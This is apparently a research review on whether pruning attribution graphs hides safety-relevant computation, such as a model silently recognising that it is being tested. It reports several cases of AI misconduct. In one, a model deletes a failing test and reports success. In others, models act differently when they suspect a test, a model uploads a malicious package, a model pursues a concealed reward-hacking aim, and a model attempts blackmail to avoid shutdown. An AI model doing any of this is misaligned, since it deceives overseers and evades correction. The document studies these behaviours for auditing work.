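These numbers allow a rough check on the verbalizer. The model mentioned testing in 1.1% of turns, but the verbalizer clearly detected awareness in the activations for only 0.3%, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the cases that were easiest to confirm. One likely reason is that it read a single position before the reply, and the model may have noticed the test only while writing. If the verbalizer also misses silent recognition, the 6.5% figure is too low.

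False alarms seem rarer, at least on ordinary work. The tool detected awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from 465 coding sessions inside Anthropic. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations where more is at stake, which would resemble the audits more closely.

The rate per conversation is much higher than the rate per turn. One audit can include several conversations that the target sees separately, and 28.7% of these conversations contained some unverbalized awareness. That seems to be the source of the widely quoted figure of about 29% of transcripts, which appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Most complete audits contained some unverbalized awareness, though this may be partly because some audits end with a "debrief" that discusses evaluation openly.

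In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation but didn't mention a test. The verbalizer described the context as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. A pruned graph of the refusal might well include uranium and danger but omit the test. If the model would have refused a real buyer for the same reasons, that graph would be a fair account of the refusal.

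Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most unverbalized awareness and the rest. The researchers also inhibited the awareness in an earlier version of the model by subtracting directions for test awareness, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted these at every layer, at roughly the highest strength that didn't cause strange outputs. The model mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more, though still less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

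Cooperation with human misuse increased the most, which would also happen if steering weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Feng and colleagues' objection therefore applies here. Anthropic's control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, so they rule out general damage from steering but not an overlap between the awareness directions and refusal.

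The same card gives an example in which the feature dictionary, rather than pruning, would have hidden the model's recognition of a test. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoders had features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects they were too small to learn one. A graph built from those features couldn't show this awareness at any pruning threshold. Anthropic didn't test whether the thoughts about a grader influenced the model's actions.

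Later models show no sign of losing this awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalize it. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same month, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models.

A model can also say it is being tested without believing it. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found that its actions were consistent with knowing this. If the model did know, a search for statements about testing would have wrongly concluded that it believed it was in a test.

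Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that silent awareness accompanied several kinds of behaviour. An investigator model read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, using a natural language autoencoder, another tool that turns activations into text. In some transcripts, the model under study treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it treated the situation as a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway, or saw an opening for an unauthorised action and took it. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and because they had been flagged, they can't show how often this happens. They do show that the same readout can accompany opposite behaviour, so an auditor can't infer how the model acted just from finding awareness in its activations.

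The newest figures are meant to count only awareness that matters to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a scale from 1 to 10, where a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

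The 43% can't be compared with the earlier 7.6% of turns or 28.7% of conversations, because those figures included awareness that had no visible connection to anything. The 43% would be strong evidence for the "recognised and used" case if the connection were causal. But the score comes from a judge's interpretation of the readouts, not from removing the awareness to see whether the choice changes. Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair because the definition itself refers to awareness that shapes a choice.

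### A model trained to mark its own recognition

In all these measurements, researchers know which prompts came from a benchmark, but not which ones the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide this missing information by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign, §, to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words.

They trained it in two stages:

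1. They fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the § marker whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. The model picked up the habit, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test.
2. They collected its responses to benchmarks that had the marker and its responses to real users that didn't. Another model edited out the reasoning about tests and markers. They then trained the model to imitate the edited responses and to prefer them to the originals. Extra pairs taught it not to omit the marker on benchmarks or add it for real users.

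A system prompt then told the model that it was an X100. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model added the marker when the researchers also told it whether it was in an evaluation, or steered it towards evaluation or non-evaluation.

| Prompts | X100 prompt only | Told it is an evaluation | Told it isn't | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
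| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

The model's response to being told plainly about the evaluation is good evidence that the marker is related to the idea of an evaluation, not only to multiple-choice formatting. However, the model rarely added the marker on tasks where it acted as an agent with tools, even after being told about the evaluation.

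Without such a statement, the marker mostly follows exam-like cues. It was more common on prompts where the original model tended to remark that this looked like a test question (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.42), and slightly less common where the original model remarked on the intention behind a request (τ = −0.09). Suspicion about intentions matters most in a safety audit, because the thought "they want to see whether I refuse" gives a model a reason to refuse. The marker is therefore a better label for recognising exam-like questions than for this suspicion.

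### Trying to predict the marker

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether existing methods could predict the marker from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the marker meant, and took readings at 11 positions in the prompt, reasoning and response.

They tried ten probes. Four came from contrasting pairs of prompts about testing and deployment, and six from the original model's reasoning, which a judge had labelled for stated awareness. They tried 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce. Each readout measured the weight on lists of words about evaluation, deployment or unrelated matters. They also asked activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations, whether the model believed it was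 being evaluated or deployed.

All three methods worked best just before the model began to reason. The table shows the AUC of each method's best version at that point.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

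The last two sets of prompts come from research on evaluation awareness. On Triggers, all three methods are close to guessing. The BBH scores are less impressive than they look because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Choosing the best of many versions and positions raises the medians further. Without the oracle training, the original model could still answer the oracle's questions, and its best version reached 0.580, so the training added little.

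The most widely used probe did worse, with a median AUC of 0.485 for the marker, even though it comes from the same earlier work as the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used to separate benchmarks from real users. Evidently, it is much easier to tell two collections of prompts apart than to tell which prompts a model recognised as tests.

The steering columns in the earlier table used this same direction. It failed to predict the marker on WildChat, with an AUC of 0.477, but adding it at several layers raised the marker rate there from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate to 0.9%. Heidari and colleagues also found that a direction could steer stated awareness without predicting it. Successfully steering a model with a direction therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

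Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unverbalised awareness, even when the model relies on obvious cues. The failure could have other causes. Two rounds of training may have changed how the model represents a test, so that tools built on the original model no longer fit. The model may also recognise some tests only after the point where the tools read it, although it is mostly consistent about adding the marker when it answers the same prompt again. The results also come from one model with one training recipe, as its makers acknowledge. Still, the results rule out treating a low score from one of these tools as evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test.

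None of these studies counted evaluation-awareness features in an attribution graph before and after pruning, so the three rows at the start remain predictions. The tools for such a test exist. Anthropic used attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). With transcoders for Donnelly and colleagues' model, researchers could trace two outputs for one exam question, the answer and the marker. If a feature strongly influenced the marker but dropped out of the answer's graph, that would be a direct example of a model recognising a test without the traced output depending on it.

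## Does a computation that leaves the output unchanged matter for safety?

The best defence of pruning by output relevance is a short argument:

1. Safety concerns what a model does.
2. The parts that pruning removes barely affect what the model does.
3. So removing them from an explanation loses nothing that matters for safety.

Auditors care about what a model knows or intends because it could change the model's actions in some other situation. If recognising a test never changed anything a model did, nobody would need to look for that recognition. The first premise, that safety concerns what a model does, is therefore reasonable as long as it covers every input, every step of a long task and every run.

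A low relevance score supports the second premise only in a much narrower sense. The score applies to one target token on one prompt. In methods such as edge attribution patching, it also depends on the corrupted prompt the researcher chose for comparison, and what counts as "barely" depends on a threshold. The argument works only if the premise usually holds in the broad sense when it holds in the narrow one.

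### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The defence is strongest where a model contains information that it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values:

u = i + j, v = i + j + k, w = k

The network's output is v, and neither u nor w contributes to it. But a probe can read i + j perfectly from u and k perfectly from w, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. Pruning would remove u and w and leave the correct explanation.

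Real probes can mislead in the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest, as word frequency does with part of speech. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed the information that probes had found in language models and measured how the models' behaviour changed. It found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depended on that property.

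In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the individual features most aligned with a truth probe are also the ones that most affect a model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked the model's sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

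Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of the statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating 16 random features changed 1%. Ablating 54 features from both lists changed 27%.

This supports selecting by effect, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. On statements that the researchers hadn't used for the rankings, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. They also selected features by their contribution to the probe's reading, accounting for how active each feature was. Ablating 16 of these changed 17.6% of the answers, although the selection used no information about the output. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to what the model used, but much of what the probe read did affect the answer.

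Selecting by effect can also find information that probes miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the image containing the objects changed the prediction, though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the prediction. With the Gaperon trigger, patching also located a signal that language probes missed.

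An effect-based test can lead to the opposite mistake when a model stores the same information twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model that has two copies of the information about a sentence's structure and uses one, while the probe learns from the other. A researcher who alters the probe's copy sees no change in the output and wrongly concludes that the model ignores sentence structure.

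### Finding the cause of a behaviour already seen

OpenAI researchers had looked for the features behind bad behaviour by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. They then used steering to test each of the features whose activity had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features with the largest differences need not cause the behaviour, so this shortlist could omit the features that do.

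Their alternative uses a single model and pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the bad behaviour and one not. For each feature i and each prompt token t, they estimate how much less likely the bad answer would become if the feature returned to its average level:

δ = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here a_t is the model's activations at that token, ā is their average over many prompts, and d_i is the feature's direction. The gradient g_t measures how changes in the activations affect the answer's log-loss, which is higher for less likely answers. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and its activity makes this answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt, subtract those for the good answer, and average over all the pairs. They typically work with about two million features, so ablating each one separately would take far too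 long.

They tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and gave 35 pairs of answers. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and gave 148 pairs. For each model, they compared two lists of 100 features. The first list had the features with the largest attribution differences, and the second had those whose activity differed most from that of an aligned model. They steered with every feature on each list, and GPT-5 graded the results.

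In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same feature ranked first on the attribution list for both models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text. It also steered most strongly towards both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

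This is good evidence that output relevance can explain a behaviour an auditor has already seen. The method also doesn't rely on one token, because its target is a whole answer. But it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can't start from a model that has only behaved well. The estimate is also poor where the gradient is close to zero, which can happen when either of two features could produce the answer alone.

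### A concealed aim in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs have also revealed an aim that a model had learned to hide. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text described a fictional Oxford study of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Later training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them, so it hid its aim when asked.

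Lindsey and colleagues traced three responses in which the model acted on this aim. In all three graphs, features for the reward models' biases contributed to the response. The researchers then inhibited those features.

| Prompt | Biased response | After inhibiting the features |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about writing the poem | Falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to call 9-1-1 | Falls from 42% to 6% |
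| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to vote | Falls from 56% to 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | Changes to "vegetables" |

The extra verse and the advice to call 9-1-1 are especially informative because nobody had trained the model to produce either; it had only read that reward models liked them. The graphs therefore showed a general aim behind behaviours that might otherwise look unrelated.

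In the soup graph, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. Features for ordinary recipe topics contributed more, presumably because training had also taught the model to mention chocolate whenever it discussed food. But steering against the bias features was enough to change the answer. A stricter pruning threshold might have removed this path, which an auditor would want to see.

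The bias features were also active when the model wasn't exploiting anything. The main one was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, whatever the topic. It was active in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain versions.

So the model represented the aim in every conversation, but its effect was easiest to see on prompts that gave the model something to exploit. In a graph for the answer to an ordinary geography question, pruning might well remove the bias features, and correctly so if they didn't affect that answer. The auditor would then see no sign of the aim. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features were always present by counting when they were active, and learned what they did by tracing the biased responses.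 Both steps were easier because they knew the aim in advance.

### Stated reasoning that doesn't match the computation

Researchers call a model's written reasoning unfaithful when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 Haiku was about to multiply by. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach those.

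Tracing the written number back to its causes showed that Haiku had used the hint, which its text didn't mention. The graph didn't show why Haiku used it at all, because that depended on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor might not have.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, turned this idea into an automatic detector. The method, published in May, has four steps:

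1. In each sentence of the reasoning, choose the tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Build an attribution graph for the sentence using only those tokens.
3. Compress each graph into a list of numbers, and represent the written sentence by the model's average activations while processing it.
4. Measure how well the two sequences match, and label the reasoning unfaithful if the mismatch is large.

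On Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning about logic, facts, mathematics and biology, the detector's accuracy ranged from 69% to 78% and its F1 score from 0.61 to 0.80. It beat 11 other methods on both measures in every subject. On the logic questions, its accuracy was 69%, while the next most accurate method reached 57.5%. The F1 scores there were much closer, at 0.61 for the detector and 0.59 for a language model that judged the text alone.

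Choosing tokens also reduced the compute needed for tracing. The detector traced 62–69% fewer tokens than an earlier circuit-based method, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. But the detector didn't always perform well on subjects it wasn't trained on. When it was trained on mathematics and tested on another subject, or the reverse, its F1 was usually less than half that of a detector trained on the test subject.

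Human annotators chose the correct labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. The results therefore show that circuits help predict what people conclude from the text. No one has yet tested on this benchmark whether circuits detect mismatches that people can't see, as in the cosine example. The detector's error rate is 22–31%, so it is better suited to choosing transcripts for closer study than to clearing a model.

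### Effects that arrive many tokens later

All these successes started from an output that showed the behaviour of interest. In a long task, the auditor may not know which output that is.

Suppose an agent is checking a company's accounts. At token 200, the line break after its instructions, it registers that the company is fictional and that this is probably a test. It then opens files and adds up figures until token 2,000, when it has to choose whether to report a suspicious payment.

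Later tokens can read what the model stored at token 200 through attention. As a simplification, write the effect of the stored recognition on the choice at token n as

effect(n) = α_n × c_n × t

Here t is the strength of the recognition, α_n is the attention from token n to token 200, and c_n is how much the copied information adds to the logit of one option relative to the other. We set t to 1 throughout.

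At token 900, the agent is writing a file name and doesn't attend to token 200, so α is 0 and the effect is zero. A graph for the file name therefore leaves out the recognition at any pruning threshold. Suppose that at token 2,000, α is 0.8 and c is 2.5, so the recognition adds 2 in favour of reporting. If "ignore" would otherwise lead by 1, "report" now leads by 1, and the probability of reporting rises from 27% to 73%.

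An auditor who traces the decision can find this effect, but the important step may be a less obvious one, such as an earlier choice not to open the folder containing the payment. The effect can also pass through the agent's own words. If recognising the test leads the agent to write "I should check everything carefully" at token 250, a graph for token 2,000 may trace the decision back to "carefully" and stop, because words already in the text count as inputs. The auditor would then need a second graph, for the word "carefully", to find the recognition.

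Huang and Liu (2026) demonstrated a delayed effect on a very small scale in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. They then increased one neuron's activity at the last token before the answer, and removed the change before the model processed the first digit of its answer. The model still wrote "1", but followed it with "5" instead of "7".

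The altered neuron had changed the keys and values that the model stores at each position and uses when it processes later tokens. When Huang and Liu swapped all the altered keys and values between the two runs, the second digits swapped too. Those in layers 32 and 33 alone accounted for about 68% of the change in the model's preference between 7 and 5. An auditor who checked only whether the next token had changed would have called the intervention harmless.

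Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the answer changed, which happened in only one of the 199 conditions they had measured. The model was already nearly undecided, with 7 about 1.5 times as likely as 5 after the "1". On another prompt, the same kind of change lowered the corresponding ratio from about 56,000 to 39,000, and the answer remained 17. The experiment proves that an effect can skip a token, but it doesn't show how often such an effect changes what a model does.

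Training encourages models to store information for later. When a model makes an error in predicting a later token, training also adjusts the computation at the earlier tokens that prediction attended to, a process known as pre-caching. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) blocked this signal while training small models on children's stories. These models were much worse at predicting text, with an average loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53.

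In Gemma 2 2B, they ablated features one at a time and calculated

Q = total change in predictions after the next token / change in the next-token prediction

A feature with a high Q has most of its effect on later tokens, so a graph for the next token understates its importance. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of Q, which is relevant to agents because they often write code. But the high-Q features contributed less than others to predictions of which words would come several tokens later, so a high Q isn't a sign of planning.

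A stored plan may also appear in graphs for the tokens between the plan and the planned word. When Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" on the line break before the second line. Steering those features changed the final word only when done at that line break. A graph for "like", in the middle of the line, also included the "rabbit" features, because the model was preparing a comparison with a rabbit.

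*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature for a future word as planning only if it also changes at least one earlier word, so the circuit for that earlier word should contain the feature. The agent's recognition of the test would not count, since it changes nothing until token 2,000, and a search for planning in this sense could miss it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model decided something early because it says so later. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked later, the models still named choices, and their answers were spread across the ten options. If an agent says at token 2,000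 that it knew from the start it was in a test, an auditor needs to change the agent's internal activity at token 200 to check that claim.

### Rare actions over many runs

The defence also has to deal with chance. If an action has probability p in each independent run, the probability that it happens at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An action with a 0.1% chance per run has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 runs and an over 99% chance in 5,000. So a feature that scores low only because its output is unlikely, like the one for the second address in the email example, can still matter in a widely used model.

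This calculation can change depending on how an application samples tokens. A common rule keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability, which would normally remove a token with a 0.1% chance. Shkolnikov measured how often sampling could return a false answer to a simple question about a log. The sampling rule left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, and excluded it in the rest. Where a false answer was possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models often ranked the true answer higher.

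Such a rule doesn't remove every rare action, though. Suppose an action requires three unusual tokens in a row, each with a 10% chance against a 90% alternative. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, but the rule keeps all three tokens because the 90% alternative alone doesn't reach 95%.

An attribution graph at the first choice could include the unusual option as an output. But the model reaches the second choice only after taking the first unusual option, and the third only after taking the second. Graphs for an ordinary run can't include these later choices, however little the auditor prunes. To graph them, the auditor would need a transcript of the rare run or would have to write its opening steps by hand.

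### Which questions a relevance score can answer

Output relevance is well suited to questions about an output that somebody has already chosen, such as why the agent reported this payment, which features lead the model to endorse false beliefs, or whether the model calculated the cosine or worked backwards from the hint. For these questions, a low score is useful evidence that part of the computation was present but did not contribute to the output, subject to the gaps left by attention, missing features and backups.

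A pruned graph can't show whether a model has an aim it hasn't yet acted on, whether it would report the payment if it thought nobody was watching, or whether it would behave differently on some untested input. A model with a hidden aim and a model without one can give the same answer to a geography question for the same reasons and have the same pruned graph.

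## Which methods can recover what output-based pruning removes?

The right remedy depends on why a computation is missing from the explanation.

| What is missing | What might recover it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that scored too low | A second target output, or a list of features exempt from pruning | Labels for the features |
| A suppressed alternative | A contrasting prompt | A similar case in which the alternative wins |
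| A backup component | Conditional co-ablation | The main component |
| A concept the features don't cover | A tool that turns activations into words | A way to check the words |
| A mechanism this input doesn't activate | Comparison with another version of the model | That other version |

Better pruning can recover only features that scored too low. Recovering anything else requires a different input, a different intervention or a different way of reading the model.

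### Changes to pruning

The easiest change is to trace several outputs for the same prompt. For the invoice-sorting model, an auditor could trace both the category it chose and the first word of a warning to a manager. The model's recognition that it is being tested might score zero for the category but high for the warning. *circuit-tracer* already supports this because it accepts any token as a target. Comparing graphs of several responses helped Lindsey and colleagues study a concealed aim, but they already knew the aim. None of the experiments described so far looked for an unknown aim by tracing outputs the model was unlikely to give.

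More evidence supports using contrasting prompts. Comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts revealed the suppressed "can't answer" features, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing used pairs of good and bad answers to find features that cause bad behaviour. In both cases, the researchers had an example of the behaviour they wanted to explain.

An auditor could also list features that represent tests, concealment and deception, and keep any that are active, whatever their score. *DifFRACT* already exempts error nodes from pruning, so this change would be easy to make. A listed feature with no measured influence on the output would appear as a node without edges, so the auditor could still see that the model had represented the concept. The list would have to be short, because a 100-token prompt with 235 active features per token has about 23,500 in total, and a list that covered 1% of them would add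 235 nodes.

A report on what pruning removed could also be organised by concept:

removed share of a concept = influence of its removed features / influence of all its features

In the earlier example, pruning dropped all ten near-duplicate features for "this looks like a test", each of which held 2% of the influence. A report by node would show that the graph kept 80% of the influence, while a report by concept would show that it lost 100% of "this looks like a test". To report by concept, the auditor would have to group the features before pruning, but the grouping methods described earlier mostly select features before grouping them. The report should also count active features, because the formula divides by zero when a concept has no influence.

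The exempt list and the report by concept are proposals made here, and none of the pruning studies described above tested them. Both depend on correct labels, and neither can show a concept for which the transcoder has no feature.

### Words the model could say

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation would tend to make a model say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

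J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J_ℓ h ) )

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix that turns the final layer's output into logits. The result is a ranked list of single tokens.

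An attribution graph uses the sensitivities of the current prompt, so a concept that doesn't affect the output there scores zero. The lens uses sensitivities averaged over the thousand prompts. Suppose strengthening some direction by one unit wouldn't change the logit for "fake" on the invoice prompt, but would raise it by 0.4 on average. If the direction's activity is 5, its contribution to "fake" is 5 × 0 = 0 in the attribution graph and, leaving aside the rescaling, 5 × 0.4 = 2 in the lens.

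This matters for dormant information. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the lens direction for "lightning" to a user's message, then had the model report any thought it detected. The model didn't write "lightning" in its reply until it reported the thought, so the concept was present for some time without affecting the words the model produced.

They also tested the lens on the model with a concealed aim that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. On neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the response. Neither word appeared on any prompt for a version trained without the aim. The logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to the activation, found neither word in the model with the aim. This is good evidence that the lens can recover what pruning would remove, because a graph pruned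 to explain the answer 391 would probably leave out the aim.

Results were more mixed for another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "secretly" that were almost absent for a clean version of the model. It returned no such signal on requests that didn't involve code.

The lens also showed signs of test recognition in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. A reviewer invited by Anthropic to comment pointed out a simpler explanation. Removing those directions makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and it then can't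 read those words back before it acts. The experiment therefore shows that the directions affect the model's behavior, but not that silent recognition was preventing blackmail.

The same reviewer judged the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer also reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 prompts. An independent attempt on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the following five tokens. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to build the lens made little difference.

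The GPT-2 result is a real failure because predicting later tokens is closer to the lens's main purpose than recovering the next one. The failure may be limited to small models, since GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the kind of shared, verbalizable representations the lens reads.

Even in large models, the lens misses a great deal. A few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable, so the lens could miss backdoors like those in the Gaperon models, which detected their triggers in the first quarter of their layers. Well-practised computations can also bypass these directions entirely, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might do the same.

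Later papers address some of the gaps. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically and find that it mostly reads out a few concepts over a short horizon, which may make it worse at detecting something a model stores for a much later step. They also propose a change that helps it read out intermediate concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses ideas that have no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", which the ordinary lens returns as two separate words.

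Gurnee and colleagues also used lens directions as the nodes of an attribution graph. On Sonnet 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the graph had nodes for 21, 42, 49 and "doubled". The edge from "doubled" to 42 was fairly weak, yet replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 42 + 7 = 49 to 63 + 7 = 70. A stricter pruning threshold could have removed a step that determined the answer. But most of the influence on the output ran through remainder nodes, which hold everything the lens directions didn't describe. This kind of graph is therefore much less complete than one built from transcoder features.

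The lens may be more useful for labelling existing features. One sparse-autoencoder feature in Gurnee and colleagues' study was most active on scientific prose, so a person might have labelled it "technical exposition". The lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model said the blackmail scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. An auditor who relied on the obvious label would have left this feature off a list of features to protect from pruning. But the lens gave a sharp reading for at most about 15% of the features at any layer.

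### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation R(z). The training minimises

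loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction. The verbalizer produces nonsense without preparation, so they first fine-tune both parts on summaries written by Claude.

The loss doesn't depend on the model's output, so a concept can appear in the description even if it has no influence on the next token. But the method can still leave out concepts that contribute little to the variance in the activations. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of that variance. A concept that supplies 1% of the variance adds at most about one percentage point to that figure, so training does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning it.

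Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in an automated audit of a model with the same concealed aim. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, and mostly revealed individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

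The benefit depended on the set-up. The features of an autoencoder trained on a later layer related to the model's habits but not to the reward models behind them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, which described the aim openly, the autoencoder added nothing. It also didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits the agents found.

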